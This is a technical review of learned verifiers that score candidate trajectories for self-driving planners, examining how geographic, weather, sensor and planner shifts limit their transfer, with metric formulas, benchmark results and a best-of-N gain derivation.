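# Distribution shift in learned driving verifiers: how geography, weather and sensors limit transfer

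## What a learned driving verifier is

A learned driving verifier is a model that scores the paths a self-driving system proposes, so that the system can reject, correct or replace a bad one. A model called the planner proposes these paths, known as candidate trajectories, which include timing and usually cover three to five seconds. Papers also call verifiers scorers, critics, evaluators or reward models. A verifier learns from driving recorded in particular places and weather, with particular vehicles, and its scores may be wrong under other conditions. Machine-learning researchers call a difference between training conditions and conditions of use a distribution shift.

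*Greedy Decoding Hides Good Plans* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a car that is standing still when it should drive on. Its planner is a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text. By default, the planner follows the likeliest continuation at each step, and here that produces a plan to keep waiting. The researchers drew sixteen more trajectories from the same planner with some randomness, then ran a small verifier over all seventeen, and it picked one in which the car pulls away. On a scale based on human ratings (explained below), the waiting plan scores 4.0, the lowest possible value, and the chosen plan scores 8.9. They attribute the planner's mistake to the fact that drivers at a stop sign set off at many different moments, so no single moment is likely and "wait" is the likeliest choice at every step.

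The verifier reduced failures to start but increased wrong starts. On 82 rated frames where the best path has the car setting off, one planner's default plan failed to start in 84% of cases, and the verifier cut that to 17%. On 22 frames where the car should have stayed put, wrong starts rose from one (5%) to seven (32%). That is a small sample, but wrong starts rose for all three planners tested.

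### Choosing, gating and rewarding

In the scene above, the verifier chooses among candidate paths. *FlowR2A* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) generates 60 proposals for each scene and ranks them with a learned selector, while several older systems score a fixed list of 8,192 trajectories. A verifier used this way can do no better than the best candidate, and it sometimes does worse. The FlowR2A selector occasionally ranked an unsafe proposal first in scenes where most of the 60 were fine.

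A gate accepts or rejects a single plan. After a rejection, the car needs an alternative, such as a corrected plan, another candidate or a controlled stop. The dangerous error is a false acceptance, in which the gate approves an unsafe or unlawful trajectory. A false rejection makes the car brake or hesitate unnecessarily. *To Route or to Adapt?* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) describes a planning system whose final gate rejects any plan that violates hard limits on sideways offset, braking distance or forward progress. That gate uses fixed rules, whereas a learned gate would apply a threshold to a verifier's score. Bao and colleagues' system is an intermediate case, since it keeps the planner's default plan unless an alternative outscores it by a set margin.

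A verifier that is good at choosing between plans may be useless as a gate that rejects bad ones. Choosing requires only the right order within one scene, and Bao and colleagues train for this by subtracting each scene's average from the scores before comparing them with the targets. If seventeen plans are all bad, a purely relative score can still identify the best of them, but it doesn't show that they are all bad.

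Verifiers can also supply rewards for training. The planner proposes a trajectory, the verifier scores it, and the training procedure makes high-scoring trajectories more likely. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which presents a set of rare driving situations from Waymo, reports two planners trained in this general way. One was rewarded for staying close to the human driver's path and the other for agreeing with human ratings. Both rewards are formulas that need a recorded path or human ratings, so neither is a learned verifier. A learned verifier could score driving that nobody has annotated. By inference, though, its errors could pass into the planner, which would then produce the trajectories the verifier overrates.

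### Rule-based evaluators and formal verification

A rule-based evaluator scores a trajectory using recorded maps and the recorded positions of other road users. Because the recording includes everyone's movement over the next few seconds, the evaluator can check for a collision with plain geometry. A car on the road has no recording of the future, so a learned verifier has to estimate the result from what is available at the time, which may be camera images, the car's recent motion or only the shape of the trajectories.

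Learned verifiers are often trained to imitate rule-based evaluators. Li, Liu and colleagues, for example, train their selector to predict the scores that a rule-based evaluator gave to the same trajectories. Such a verifier can fail because it predicts the scores poorly, or because it accurately predicts scores based on rules that leave something out.

Formal verification is different from learned verification, despite the similar name. It proves that a stated property holds in every situation allowed by a mathematical model of the system. For example, the property might be that the car can always stop behind the vehicle in front if that vehicle brakes no harder than a given rate. The proof is guaranteed to apply to the real system only if the model's assumptions are true. A learned verifier proves nothing; it returns a number that was usually right on past data. *Towards learning-based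 planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) says that learned planners lack formal safety guarantees and are therefore potentially unsafe and hard to certify. The same concern applies to a verifier that is itself a neural network.

### The PDMS formula

The rule-based score that recurs most often in this field is the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS). It belongs to NAVSIM, a benchmark that *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced. The evaluator takes a four-second plan, simulates a car following it in steps of a tenth of a second, and computes

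PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 C) / 12

Each part lies between 0 and 1:

- NC (no at-fault collision) is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and otherwise 1.
- DAC (drivable-area compliance) is 0 if any corner of the car leaves the drivable area at any moment, and otherwise 1.
- EP (ego progress, "ego" being the field's word for the car under test) is the distance covered along the route as a share of what a rule-based reference planner could safely cover.
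- TTC (time to collision) is 0 if at any moment the car, holding its speed and heading, would cause a collision within one second, and otherwise 1.
- C (comfort) is 1 if acceleration, jerk and turning rates stay within fixed bounds throughout, and otherwise 0.

Suppose a plan is a little slow but otherwise clean, with NC = DAC = TTC = C = 1 and EP = 0.8. The bracket is 4 + 5 + 2 = 11, so the score is 11/12, or 0.917. If the same plan clips the kerb, DAC = 0 and the score is 0 whatever the other parts are. If it instead has a near miss, with TTC = 0 and the other values as in the first case, the score is 0.5.

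Papers usually print the average of each part over all test scenes, and *S2Planner* (2026) warns against putting those averages back into the formula. For example, if the plan for one scene fails only on NC and the plan for another fails only on DAC, both score 0 and so does their average. But NC and DAC each average 0.5, so the formula would give 0.25 with full marks in the bracket.

Human drivers score 94.8 out of 100 on NAVSIM's test scenes. Holding speed and heading constant scores 20.6. A simple model that uses only the car's own motion and navigation command, without cameras or lidar, scores 65.6.

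The formula also omits traffic rules that matter for transfer between countries. It ignores traffic lights and stop signs, and Li, Liu and colleagues note that it gives driving direction a weight of zero. A plan can therefore keep to the wrong side of an empty road without losing points. NAVSIM's second version partly fixes this with an extended score, EPDMS, which adds driving direction and traffic lights as multipliers, so that a clear violation of either brings the score to zero. It also adds lane keeping and a stricter treatment of comfort to the bracket, and gives a plan full marks on any part of the score where the human driver failed too.

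Bao and colleagues measured how much of this score a verifier can recover for three planners on NAVSIM. The best of seventeen candidates beat the default plan by 6.2 to 9.0 points. A verifier trained on PDMS raised one planner's score from 85.84 to 86.59 but helped the other two little.

### Displacement error and human ratings

Displacement error is the distance in metres between a planned path and the one the human driver took. Papers report it as L2 or, averaged over the whole path, as ADE. It is popular because it needs only a recording of the drive, without a map or labels for other road users. However, it counts any departure from one driver's choice as an error. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) gives the example of merging left or right on a motorway, where the two errors can be identical in metres even though one merge is safe and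 the other hits a car.

For Waymo's Rater Feedback Score (RFS), trained raters score three different five-second trajectories from 0 to 10 at one critical moment in each scene. Each trajectory starts with 10 points and loses two for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and one for needless braking or inefficiency. Raters can deduct more when there are several faults. A trajectory whose only fault is breaking a traffic rule can therefore keep 8 points, whereas EPDMS would give zero for running a red light.

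The metric then compares the planner's trajectory with the rated ones at three and five seconds. At speeds above 11 metres per second (about 40 km/h), each rated path has a tolerance of 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthwise at three seconds, and 1.8 and 7.2 metres at five seconds. At low speeds these distances are halved. A trajectory within the tolerance gets the rated path's score. Beyond it, the score falls tenfold for each additional multiple of the tolerance, so above 11 metres per second, a trajectory 1.2 metres to the side of a 10-point path at three seconds gets 10 × 0.1^0.2, or about 6.3. The metric uses the best match among the three rated paths, averages the two time points, and raises any result below 4 to 4.

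How close a planned path is to the human driver's is only loosely related to how highly raters score it. Across 19 entries to Waymo's challenge, Xu and colleagues found a mild correlation between average displacement error (ADE) and rater feedback score (RFS), and one entry with among the lowest displacement errors had a lower RFS than most of the others. Using Bao and colleagues' verifier to choose paths cut displacement error by about 15% for three planners on Waymo data, but RFS on the rated validation frames fell slightly for two of them. Whether a verifier is said to improve planning therefore depends on which measure its developers chose.

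### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

In an open-loop test, the model responds once to a recorded moment. In a closed-loop test, a simulator carries out the model's plan and the model then responds to the new situation. This cycle repeats, so small errors can build up. Bench2Drive is a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA, a driving simulator with computer-generated streets. Its Success Rate, as *DriveDPO* (2025) defines it, counts only routes that the car finishes in time and without a traffic violation. NAVSIM lies between the two types. It simulates four seconds of driving, but the planner produces only one plan, and the other road users follow their recorded paths even if the car under test cuts across them.

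Evidence on how well tests on recorded scenes predict closed-loop driving is mixed. *NAVSIM* compared 151 planners in a simulator built on the same family of recordings and found that PDMS tracked closed-loop results better than a displacement-based score did. Aich and colleagues ran a similar comparison with 82 model variants in CARLA, where PDMS correlated less well. Even the new metric they propose reached a correlation of only 0.69 with driving results. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues fine-tuned a planner on three American cities and tested it in Singapore. Its open-loop sideways offset improved from 8.64 to 5.60 metres, but its closed-loop score fell from 0.858 to 0.598. All three studies tested planners, but they suggest that a verifier's good choices on recorded scenes are weak evidence of good driving when each choice affects the next scene.

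### Where the public data come from

Most published results rest on a handful of datasets, and those come from few places.

| Dataset | Places | Size | Usual test |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | Boston, Singapore | 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds | Open-loop, displacement error |
| nuPlan | Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas, Singapore | 1,282 hours | Open-loop and closed-loop |
| NAVSIM | The four nuPlan cities | About 103,000 training and 12,000 test samples | Four-second simulation, PDMS or EPDMS |
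| Waymo end-to-end set | Cities with names withheld | 4,021 segments | Open-loop, RFS and ADE |
| Bench2Drive | CARLA simulator | 220 test routes in 44 kinds of scenario | Closed-loop |

NAVSIM is a filtered subset of nuPlan, so results on the two are not independent evidence about geography. NAVSIM also lacks heavy rain and night driving, because Karnchanachari and colleagues left both out of nuPlan to avoid spoiling the automatic labels. The route and scenario counts for Bench2Drive come from *SparseDriveV2* (2026).

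Three cities supply most of the scenes in the Waymo set, and the others appear only in the test portion. The set therefore tests transfer to new cities, but outsiders cannot tell how the cities differ because their names are withheld.

Singapore is the only nuPlan city with left-hand traffic. The protocol that Li, Javanmardi and colleagues used includes about 9,000 scenes from Singapore, roughly 13% of the total, and 58,000 from the three American cities. Because all the left-hand traffic comes from one city, the data cannot separate its effect from the effects of other things particular to Singapore.

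### Three kinds of distribution shift

Let x be the input to the verifier, τ a candidate trajectory and y the correct verdict on it. The joint probability of the three is p(x) × p(τ | x) × p(y | x, τ). The first factor is how often the input occurs, the second is how often the planner proposes that trajectory for that input, and the third is the probability that y is then the correct verdict. A change in any of these factors is a distribution shift, and each needs a different remedy.

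A change in p(x) is a change in the verifier's inputs. For example, a verifier trained on nuPlan might be used on a wet road at night, where a stopped lorry appears only as a dim shape behind glare. A plan that hits the lorry is as wrong as it would be at noon, but the lorry is harder to recognise. Training on recordings from wet nights should help.

When p(y | x, τ) changes, the correct verdict for the same input changes. On an empty street with no markings, a plan that keeps to the right is correct in Boston and wrong in Singapore, though the two images may look alike. Customs can have the same effect within one country. Karnchanachari and colleagues mention Pittsburgh's local custom about who goes first at left turns. More recordings alone do not resolve such cases, because the verifier also needs an input that distinguishes the places, such as a map or a location.

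When p(τ | x) changes, the verifier faces different candidates, and this can happen even where the car has driven before. The FlowR2A selector first learned from the fixed list of 8,192 trajectories, which differ from its planner's proposals, so Li, Liu and colleagues added a second round of training on those proposals. A software update to the planner could create the same mismatch. This need not always do harm. Bao and colleagues report that their verifier, which uses the motion of the trajectories and the car but no images, transferred from one planner to another without retraining.

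A move from Boston to Singapore can bring several shifts at once. The streets look different, traffic drives on the left instead of the right, and a planner trained in America may propose mostly paths that drift to the right. If every candidate path does this, even a verifier that scores paths perfectly has no good one to choose.

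## How verifiers learn to score a plan

A verifier's inputs and labels determine what it carries over from its training region. A label is the verdict that developers attach to each training example, and it can come from a human driver's recorded path, a rule-based evaluator or another model. *Trajectory Evaluation via Rollout-Free World Model for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) describes Hydra-MDP, a 2024 system in which several output layers learn to reproduce the scores of a rule-based evaluator and the choices of human drivers.

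Three verifiers from 2026 apply that idea in different ways. Sample-and-Verify, the system by Bao and colleagues that got the standing car moving, learns from recorded human driving and receives no images. *DriveVer* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network with input from four cameras on rule-based scores. *DriveReward* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns a VLM into a verifier and takes some of its labels from a larger VLM.

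| Verifier | Input besides the trajectory | Source of labels | Output | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample-and-Verify | Recent motion, navigation command, other candidates, planner's likelihood | Recorded human path | One relative score per candidate | Waymo set; separate versions for NAVSIM |
| DriveVer | Four cameras, speed, acceleration, navigation command | PDMS and recorded human path | Whether to correct the plan, and in which direction | 14,000 NAVSIM scenes |
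| DriveReward-1B | Front camera, speed, acceleration, navigation command | Parts of PDMS, recorded human path, a larger VLM | Written reasoning and seven scores | NAVSIM scenes, after general driving data |

### Labels from recorded human driving

The Sample-and-Verify network is tiny, with two hidden layers of 128 units each. For each of the seventeen candidates it receives the motion of the trajectory itself, including speed, acceleration, heading and the moment the car sets off. It also receives the trajectory's agreement with the other candidates, the likelihood the planner gave it, and the car's recent motion and navigation command. In training, candidate k has the target

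y_k = TR_k − λ × ADE_k

TR is a trust-region score. It works much like Waymo's rater score, but allows a tolerance around the human driver's path. ADE covers five seconds, and λ is a weight, normally 1. A safe plan that differs clearly from the human's therefore loses points on both TR and ADE.

The training procedure then minimises the average, over all candidates in a scene, of

[(s_k − s̄) − (y_k − ȳ)]²

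where s_k is the network's score and a bar marks the scene's average. If three candidates have targets of 8, 5 and 2, network scores of 1, −2 and −5 produce no loss at all, because the gaps between them are right. A score of 1 has no fixed meaning, so a threshold set in one city would mean nothing in another.

The system uses a margin m, by which an alternative must beat the planner's default plan. Bao and colleagues chose m using 630 frames held out from the Waymo training data. On Waymo validation frames, larger predicted advantages went with larger real reductions in displacement error, which the margin depends on. They did not test whether this relationship holds in other conditions.

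The car's motion matters most to the verifier. When Bao and colleagues removed the car's recent motion and command from the inputs and retrained the verifier, displacement error rose by 0.22 to 0.28 metres for the three planners. Removing the comparison with other candidates raised it by less than 0.1 metres. The verifier mainly checks whether a plan continues the present motion as a human driver would. This suggests that rain on the lens or a new camera cannot affect the verifier directly, which should help transfer, although either can make the planner's candidates worse. The drawback is that the verifier cannot detect a red light or a pedestrian.

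The verifier learns driving habits from its training region, such as how long people wait before they set off. In Waymo training frames with a stationary car, the human driver set off within five seconds 43% of the time, and 68% of the time at stop signs. Without an image, the verifier has to rely on such regularities. On 238 validation frames where the human kept waiting, it roughly doubled each planner's displacement error, from about 0.2 metres to between 0.4 and 0.5. The same weakness caused the false starts on the rated frames. The verifier would probably cause more false starts in a city where drivers wait longer at lights, but nobody has measured this.

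Bao and colleagues measured transfer between planners. They trained a verifier only on candidates from one planner, Cosmos-Reason2, and applied it without retraining to two others. With Qwen3-VL, displacement error was 1.75 metres, against 1.72 with a verifier trained for that planner. With Alpamayo-1.5, it was 1.52 metres with either verifier. However, Alpamayo-1.5's human-rating score was 7.90 with its own verifier but 7.78 with the transferred one, slightly below the 7.81 of its default plan without any verifier. Only the candidates changed in this test; the streets, weather and cameras stayed the same.

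The verifier may also help less in new cities, though the evidence is weak. It cut Alpamayo-1.5's displacement error by about 15% on the validation frames and by about 10%, from 2.99 to 2.68 metres, on the official Waymo test portion, which adds new cities. The smaller gain could instead mean that the test frames are harder, and Bao and colleagues do not split the result by city.

Their NAVSIM experiment is weaker evidence of transfer than the label "cross-dataset" might suggest. They trained a new verifier for each planner on 7,989 NAVSIM scenes, so the experiment tests whether the method works again after retraining, not whether a verifier transfers zero-shot. The verifiers reduced displacement error by 10 to 24%, but the best of the three planners' PDMS fell from 89.90 to 89.39. With a verifier trained on PDMS itself, that planner's score still fell, to 89.63.

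### Labels from a rule-based evaluator

DriveVer examines the single plan that a finished planner produces. It has 34 million parameters and takes about 80 milliseconds per trajectory on a consumer graphics card. It uses images from four cameras, which face forward, front-left, front-right and back. He and colleagues use a frozen image network to compress each view into 16 short vectors, and the verifier relates the plan to all 64 vectors.

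Recordings of human driving contain few bad plans, so He and colleagues had to make some. They sorted human trajectories from NAVSIM by speed, acceleration and navigation command. For each of 14,000 scenes, they drew 16 trajectories that suited the car's current state and computed the PDMS of each. They balanced the sets so that plans scoring above and below 0.5 were equally common, and used the human driver's own path as the reference. *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (2026) reports that redesigning the scorer's training set improved NAVSIM results while the planner stayed frozen. The new set came from shifting the human path sideways and lengthwise.

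DriveVer has two outputs, or heads. The confidence head estimates whether the plan needs correcting. Its label is 0 if the plan's PDMS is above 94.8, the average for human drivers on NAVSIM, and 1 otherwise. He et al. describe the output as a safety score, but a plan can also be labelled 1 for making too little progress. A plan with full marks for everything except progress (EP) passes 94.8 only if its EP is above about 0.875. At EP = 0.8, it scores 91.7 and gets the same label as a plan that ends in a collision, despite its full marks for safety.

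The refinement head predicts a direction û. This is a list of changes to position and heading at every point of the plan, scaled to a total length of 1, and its training target points from the plan towards the human driver's path. The loss is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true directions, so the head learns which way to move the plan but not how far. If the confidence head's output exceeds 0.75, DriveVer replaces the plan τ with

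τ + 0.5 × û

The correction is probably small. If the coordinates are in metres and the plan has eight points, shifting all eight sideways equally moves each by 0.5/√8, or about 18 centimetres. That can take a car slightly further from a row of parked vehicles, but it can't move the plan to the other side of the road.

Both heads depend on the four nuPlan cities, but in different ways. The confidence head learns a score that gives driving direction no weight, so a plan on the wrong side of an empty road can be labelled "no correction needed". The refinement head learns from human paths, which keep left in Singapore and right in the other three cities. It could in principle learn from the images which side to use. He et al. trained and tested DriveVer only on NAVSIM and report no separate figures for Singapore.

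### Labels from a larger model

DriveReward-1B starts from InternVL3-1B, a VLM with about a billion parameters. It receives the front camera image and text giving the navigation command, the car's speed and acceleration, and the coordinates of the trajectory. It writes out its reasoning, then gives seven scores. Five are the parts of PDMS, and NAVSIM's evaluator supplies their labels.

The other two scores cover faults that PDMS misses. Command following is 1 if the plan ends within a set sideways distance of where the human driver ended up, and 0 otherwise. It penalises a car that drives safely past its exit, which PDMS would reward. For legality, Chen and colleagues showed each scene to Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a much larger VLM, with the trajectory drawn into the image. To help the model, they also marked collision points and places where the plan left the drivable area. It gave 0 for running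 a red light, 0.5 for crossing a solid line and 1 otherwise. The researchers then trained DriveReward-1B on the same images without any markings.

On 5,000 samples from NAVSIM's test scenes, DriveReward-1B judged collisions correctly in 80.6% of cases and drivable-area violations in 81.2%. InternVL3-8B, a general VLM eight times its size, scored 64.2% and 63.7% without special training. DriveReward-1B still misjudges collisions about one time in five, even in cities covered by its training data. Chen and colleagues do not separate false acceptances from false rejections, a split that matters more than overall accuracy when a verifier is used as a gate. The average error on progress is 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a plan with full marks on the other metrics, an error of that size shifts the PDMS by almost 10 points out of 100.

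The 97.6% accuracy on legality overstates the model's ability, because violations are rare in the data and a model that called every plan legal would also score well. DriveReward-1B learned about traffic law only from Qwen's judgements of two rules, on lights and lane markings, in NAVSIM's four cities. Chen and colleagues do not report checking those labels against human judges. The model also has only a front camera, which the researchers name as a limitation, so it has no view of a vehicle approaching from behind.

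### More progress, slightly less safety

On NAVSIM, DriveVer helped the DiffusionDrive planner most, raising its PDMS by 0.9 points, from 88.1 to 89.0. Three stronger planners gained between 0.1 and 0.6 points. Chen and colleagues also tested one of these three, the VLM-based AdaThinkDrive, using DriveReward-1B to choose among four of its plans, so the results for this planner can be compared.

| AdaThinkDrive on NAVSIM | NC | DAC | TTC | EP | PDMS |
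|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default plan | 98.4 | 97.8 | 95.2 | 84.4 | 90.3 |
| Default plan corrected by DriveVer | 98.2 | 97.8 | 94.5 | 87.3 | 90.9 |
| DriveReward-1B's choice among four | 98.0 | 97.5 | 94.1 | 87.1 | 90.5 |
| Best choice among four, known afterwards | 99.1 | 98.8 | 97.2 | 87.9 | 93.0 |

Always choosing the best of the four plans would have gained 2.7 points, while choosing with DriveReward-1B gained 0.2. Perfect choices would have improved both safety and progress, but DriveReward-1B's choices achieved about three quarters of the extra progress and did slightly worse on every safety measure. On roughly 12,000 test scenes, the 0.4-point drop in NC means about 50 more scenes with an at-fault collision, if each such scene scores zero.

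DriveVer shows the same pattern. For all four planners that He and colleagues tested, progress rose and time to collision got worse, and for two of them the collision score also fell. The safety scores hardly changed on NAVSIM's second version, where gains ranged from 0.1 to 1.0 points, so the loss of safety is small and depends on the scoring rules. It is still consistent with the false starts seen with Sample-and-Verify. Three verifiers with different inputs and labels all made cars drive further. For the two that learn from PDMS, a likely reason is that these planners already score above 94 on every other part but only between 82 and 90 on progress, so most of the points left to gain are in progress.

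If this tendency persists in unfamiliar conditions, where hazards are harder to recognise, the verifiers' most common error will be to accept an unsafe plan. This is an inference, because all of these results come from the conditions the verifiers were trained in.

A verifier also has to learn when to leave a plan unchanged. When He and colleagues switched off the confidence head and corrected every plan, the score of the strongest planner, DrivoR, fell from 93.7 to 93.5. With the head switched on, it reached 93.8. The head improved the other three planners' scores by only 0.1 points.

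### A learned reward in CARLA

Chen and colleagues also tested DriveReward-1B as a source of rewards outside its training data. They trained an 8-billion-parameter VLM to drive using Bench2Drive recordings from the CARLA simulator, then trained it further with one of three rewards. The driving score in the table combines route completion with penalties for violations.

| Reward in the further training | Driving score | Success Rate | Comfort |
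|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.2 | 14.5 | 42.9 |
| PDMS as predicted by DriveReward-1B | 51.4 | 20.8 | 19.2 |
| PDMS from the rule-based evaluator | 55.0 | 25.0 | 14.8 |
| Rule-based PDMS plus DriveReward-1B's scores for command following and legality | 57.1 | 27.2 | 11.4 |

This is the most encouraging result on transfer for any of the three verifiers. In CARLA, the learned reward raised the driving score by 11.2 points, about three quarters of the 14.8 points gained with the rule-based reward. On NAVSIM, which was in-domain for the verifier, the learned reward gave an 8-billion-parameter planner about half the gain of the rule-based one, raising PDMS from 85.6 to 86.8 rather than 87.9. Shares of two different scores are only roughly comparable, but these show no sign of a collapse in CARLA.

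Comfort fell from 42.9 to 19.2 with the learned reward and to 14.8 with the rule-based one. Because the drop also occurs without the verifier, an error in the verifier's transfer cannot explain it. The target is the more likely cause, since comfort accounts for only 2 of the 12 points in the bracketed part of the PDMS formula.

CARLA may not have been entirely new to the verifier. Only the final stage of training used nuPlan data exclusively, although Chen and colleagues describe the model as trained on nothing else. Before that stage, they trained it on about 800,000 questions and answers from ten other driving datasets. They do not name CARLA as a source for any of these datasets, but they also do not specify which part of one of them, DriveLM, they used, so simulated scenes may have been included. If they were, the zero-shot claim would be weaker. Skipping the earlier stage barely changed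 accuracy on NAVSIM (80.52% instead of 80.58% for collisions), but Chen and colleagues did not repeat the CARLA test without it.

The test also measures the trained planner, not the accuracy of the verifier's individual scores. Reward training can work despite many wrong scores as long as better plans score higher on average, but a gate has to score each plan correctly. Chen and colleagues give no accuracy figure for CARLA scenes comparable to the 80.6% on NAVSIM. Such a figure would show whether DriveReward-1B could serve as a gate in CARLA.

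Wang and colleagues built an evaluator that ranks 1,024 trajectories using cameras and lidar, and it reached a PDMS of 90.5 on NAVSIM. They trained it for another 30,000 steps before testing it on Bench2Drive, which runs in CARLA, so the Bench2Drive result doesn't show how well the evaluator transfers without retraining.

### Tests outside the training region

A literature search found no study that trained a driving verifier in one country and tested it in another. Planners have been tested this way. *Less is More* (2025), for instance, takes a planner trained on nuScenes recordings from Boston and Singapore and tests it in Delft and Oxford without further training. *A Concept for Efficient Scalability of Automated Driving* (2025) proposes a separate reward model for each country, but lists as an open question how many scenarios and trajectories a valid model would need.

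Jaiswal (2026), in *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization*, trained a model on nuPlan to predict how traffic develops, and used its prediction error as a "surprise score" for scenes from Miami and Austin. Replacing part of the nuPlan data with recordings from those two cities, while keeping the total size the same, lowered the average surprise by 16.5%. The score rates how unusual a whole scene is rather than how good a candidate trajectory is, so lower surprise does not mean that a verifier would judge plans better.

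*Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct test. Its system, ZTRS, scores a fixed list of trajectories and drives the one it scores highest. New surroundings cannot change the list, so a bad choice is the scorer's error unless the list contains nothing suitable. Li, Chang and colleagues trained ZTRS on NAVSIM with EPDMS as the reward, then ran it without further training in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator that rebuilds real recorded streets and renders what the car's cameras would see.

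HUGSIM's main measure, the HD-Score, multiplies the share of the route completed by the average of safety and comfort scores taken at each step. ZTRS scored 66.9 out of 100 on easy scenarios and 9.8 on extreme ones, where other vehicles drive aggressively. Its overall score is 32.9 in the paper's results table but 28.9 in the text. GTRS-Dense, another trajectory scorer trained on NAVSIM, scored 28.2 overall, and LTF, a planner that outputs a single path without scoring alternatives, scored 24.8. On extreme scenarios, GTRS-Dense scored 5.8, lower than LTF's 8.1.

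These gaps are not large compared with the noise in the benchmark. *VLG-Drive* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared planners on 420 HUGSIM scenarios and found a lead of 4.7 points, with a 95% interval from 1.1 to 8.4. If the uncertainty is similar here, the 3.4-point gap between GTRS-Dense and LTF could be due to chance. The safest conclusion is that scorers trained on NAVSIM are still somewhat useful in scenes rebuilt from other datasets, mostly in easier traffic.

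Whether they keep it in other countries is harder to tell. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026), which uses the same number of scenarios at each level of difficulty, lists where the 345 come from:

- 128 from Waymo
- 87 from nuScenes
- 79 from KITTI-360
- 51 from PandaSet

Both nuScenes cities are also NAVSIM cities, so a quarter of the test may involve no new city. The German scenes come from KITTI-360 and also differ in their cameras. The *HUGSIM* (2024) benchmark uses two forward-facing stereo cameras and two fisheye cameras at the sides for these scenes, so a low score on them could be due to the location or the cameras. Li, Chang and colleagues report their results only by difficulty.

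*WA-JEPA* (2026) splits HUGSIM scores by source for a set of 436 scenarios. All five systems it compares did worse on the German KITTI-360 scenes than on average over the four sources. DrivoR, which scores its own proposals, averaged 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1 but got 0.22 on KITTI-360. LTF dropped more steeply, from 0.23 to 0.10. These scores are for whole systems, so they cannot show whether DrivoR proposed poor paths in the German scenes or ranked good ones too low.

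Another test by Li, Chang and colleagues keeps the NAVSIM cities but changes the images. Navhard, a difficult NAVSIM test set, first scores plans in recorded scenes and then in synthetic ones, rendered from positions that the car might have reached. For one version of ZTRS, drivable-area compliance fell from 97.6 to 90.4 between the two stages, and lane keeping fell from 96.2 to 60.4. Most of this decline comes from the synthetic starting positions, which are harder. A rule-based planner with perfect knowledge of the surroundings also fell, from 98.8 to 90.6 in drivable-area compliance and from 99.3 to 73.7 in lane keeping. ZTRS lost more than this planner only in lane keeping, so only that difference might reflect unfamiliar images.

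Changing the length of the list gives cleaner evidence. Li, Chang and colleagues trained ZTRS on 16,384 trajectories, then let it choose from either all of them or only 8,192. In ordinary NAVSIM scenes, the shorter list lowered EPDMS from 85.3 to 82.0, as expected when good options are removed. In the synthetic scenes, which use rendered images, it raised the score from 57.1 to 60.7, and from 50.5 to 59.9 for a version with a larger image network. Each comparison used the same scenes and the same trained scorer, so in the synthetic scenes the longer list must have contained trajectories that ZTRS scored too highly and chose over better ones.

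## How unfamiliar conditions lead to a wrong choice

Suppose a planner proposes several candidate trajectories for one scene. The verifier's score for candidate k can be written as

s_k = q_k + b + e_k

where q_k is the plan's true quality, b is an error common to the whole scene, and e_k is an error particular to that plan. If low sun makes the entire street look hazardous, every plan scores too low by the same amount, which is a change in b. If the verifier overlooks a parked van, only the plans that run into the van score too high, which is a change in their e_k. Unfamiliar conditions can make both errors larger. How much harm they do depends on how the system uses the scores.

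### Ranking plans and applying a threshold

Ranking depends only on the differences between scores in the same scene:

s_1 − s_2 = (q_1 − q_2) + (e_1 − e_2)

The common error b cancels when plans are compared, so it can't change which plan comes first. But a gate compares a single score with a fixed threshold t. The condition q + b + e > t is equivalent to q + e > t − b, so a common error of +2 has the same effect as lowering the threshold by 2.

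For example, suppose plan A has a true quality of 8, plan B has a true quality of 5, the threshold is 6, and there are no plan-specific errors. Where b = 0, the gate accepts A and rejects B. In a new city where b = +2, the scores are 10 and 7. A still ranks first, but the gate now falsely accepts B as well. Where b = −3, the scores are 5 and 2, and the gate rejects both plans even though A is good. Subtracting the new city's average score would not reliably fix this, because a low average can also mean that the planner produces worse plans there.

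The selection margin in Sample-and-Verify compares two scores from the same scene, so an error that shifts both equally cancels out, whereas DriveVer compares one output with a fixed threshold. However, if fog halves all the differences between scores, the ranking stays the same, but a plan needs a true advantage of 2 points to meet a 1-point margin, so the system will keep the planner's default plan more often.

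The two kinds of error also affect how to read a published correlation between scores and quality. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had a language model score four answers to each of 5,000 chat prompts. Across all the answers, the scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference ratings. Subtracting each prompt's average from both reduced the correlation to 0.27. Choosing the top-scoring answer gave 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have given. Most of the variation was between prompts (74% for the model's scores and 81% for the reference ratings), and agreement about which prompts get good answers does not help a judge choose among answers to the same prompt.

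The same probably applies to driving scenes, though this is an inference. Almost any plan does well on an empty motorway and many do badly at a crowded junction, so a verifier's scores could correlate highly with how well plans do across a mixed set of scenes and still rank the plans within each scene poorly. The correlation within scenes is the relevant one for choosing between plans.

### The expected gain from choosing the best of N

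The within-scene correlation r also determines how much a verifier can be expected to gain. Let σ be the spread (standard deviation) of true quality among the candidates in a scene and μ their average quality. Assume that each candidate's score and quality are jointly normal, and that the candidates are independent draws. The derivation has three steps:

1. Express each score in standard units, z_k = (s_k − average score) / spread of scores. The common error b drops out here.
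2. For jointly normal quantities, the expected quality of a plan with standardised score z_k is μ + r × σ × z_k.
3. The verifier chooses the plan with the largest z_k. The average value of the largest of N independent standard normal draws is a known number, m(N).

The expected gain over a randomly chosen candidate is therefore

gain = r × σ × m(N)

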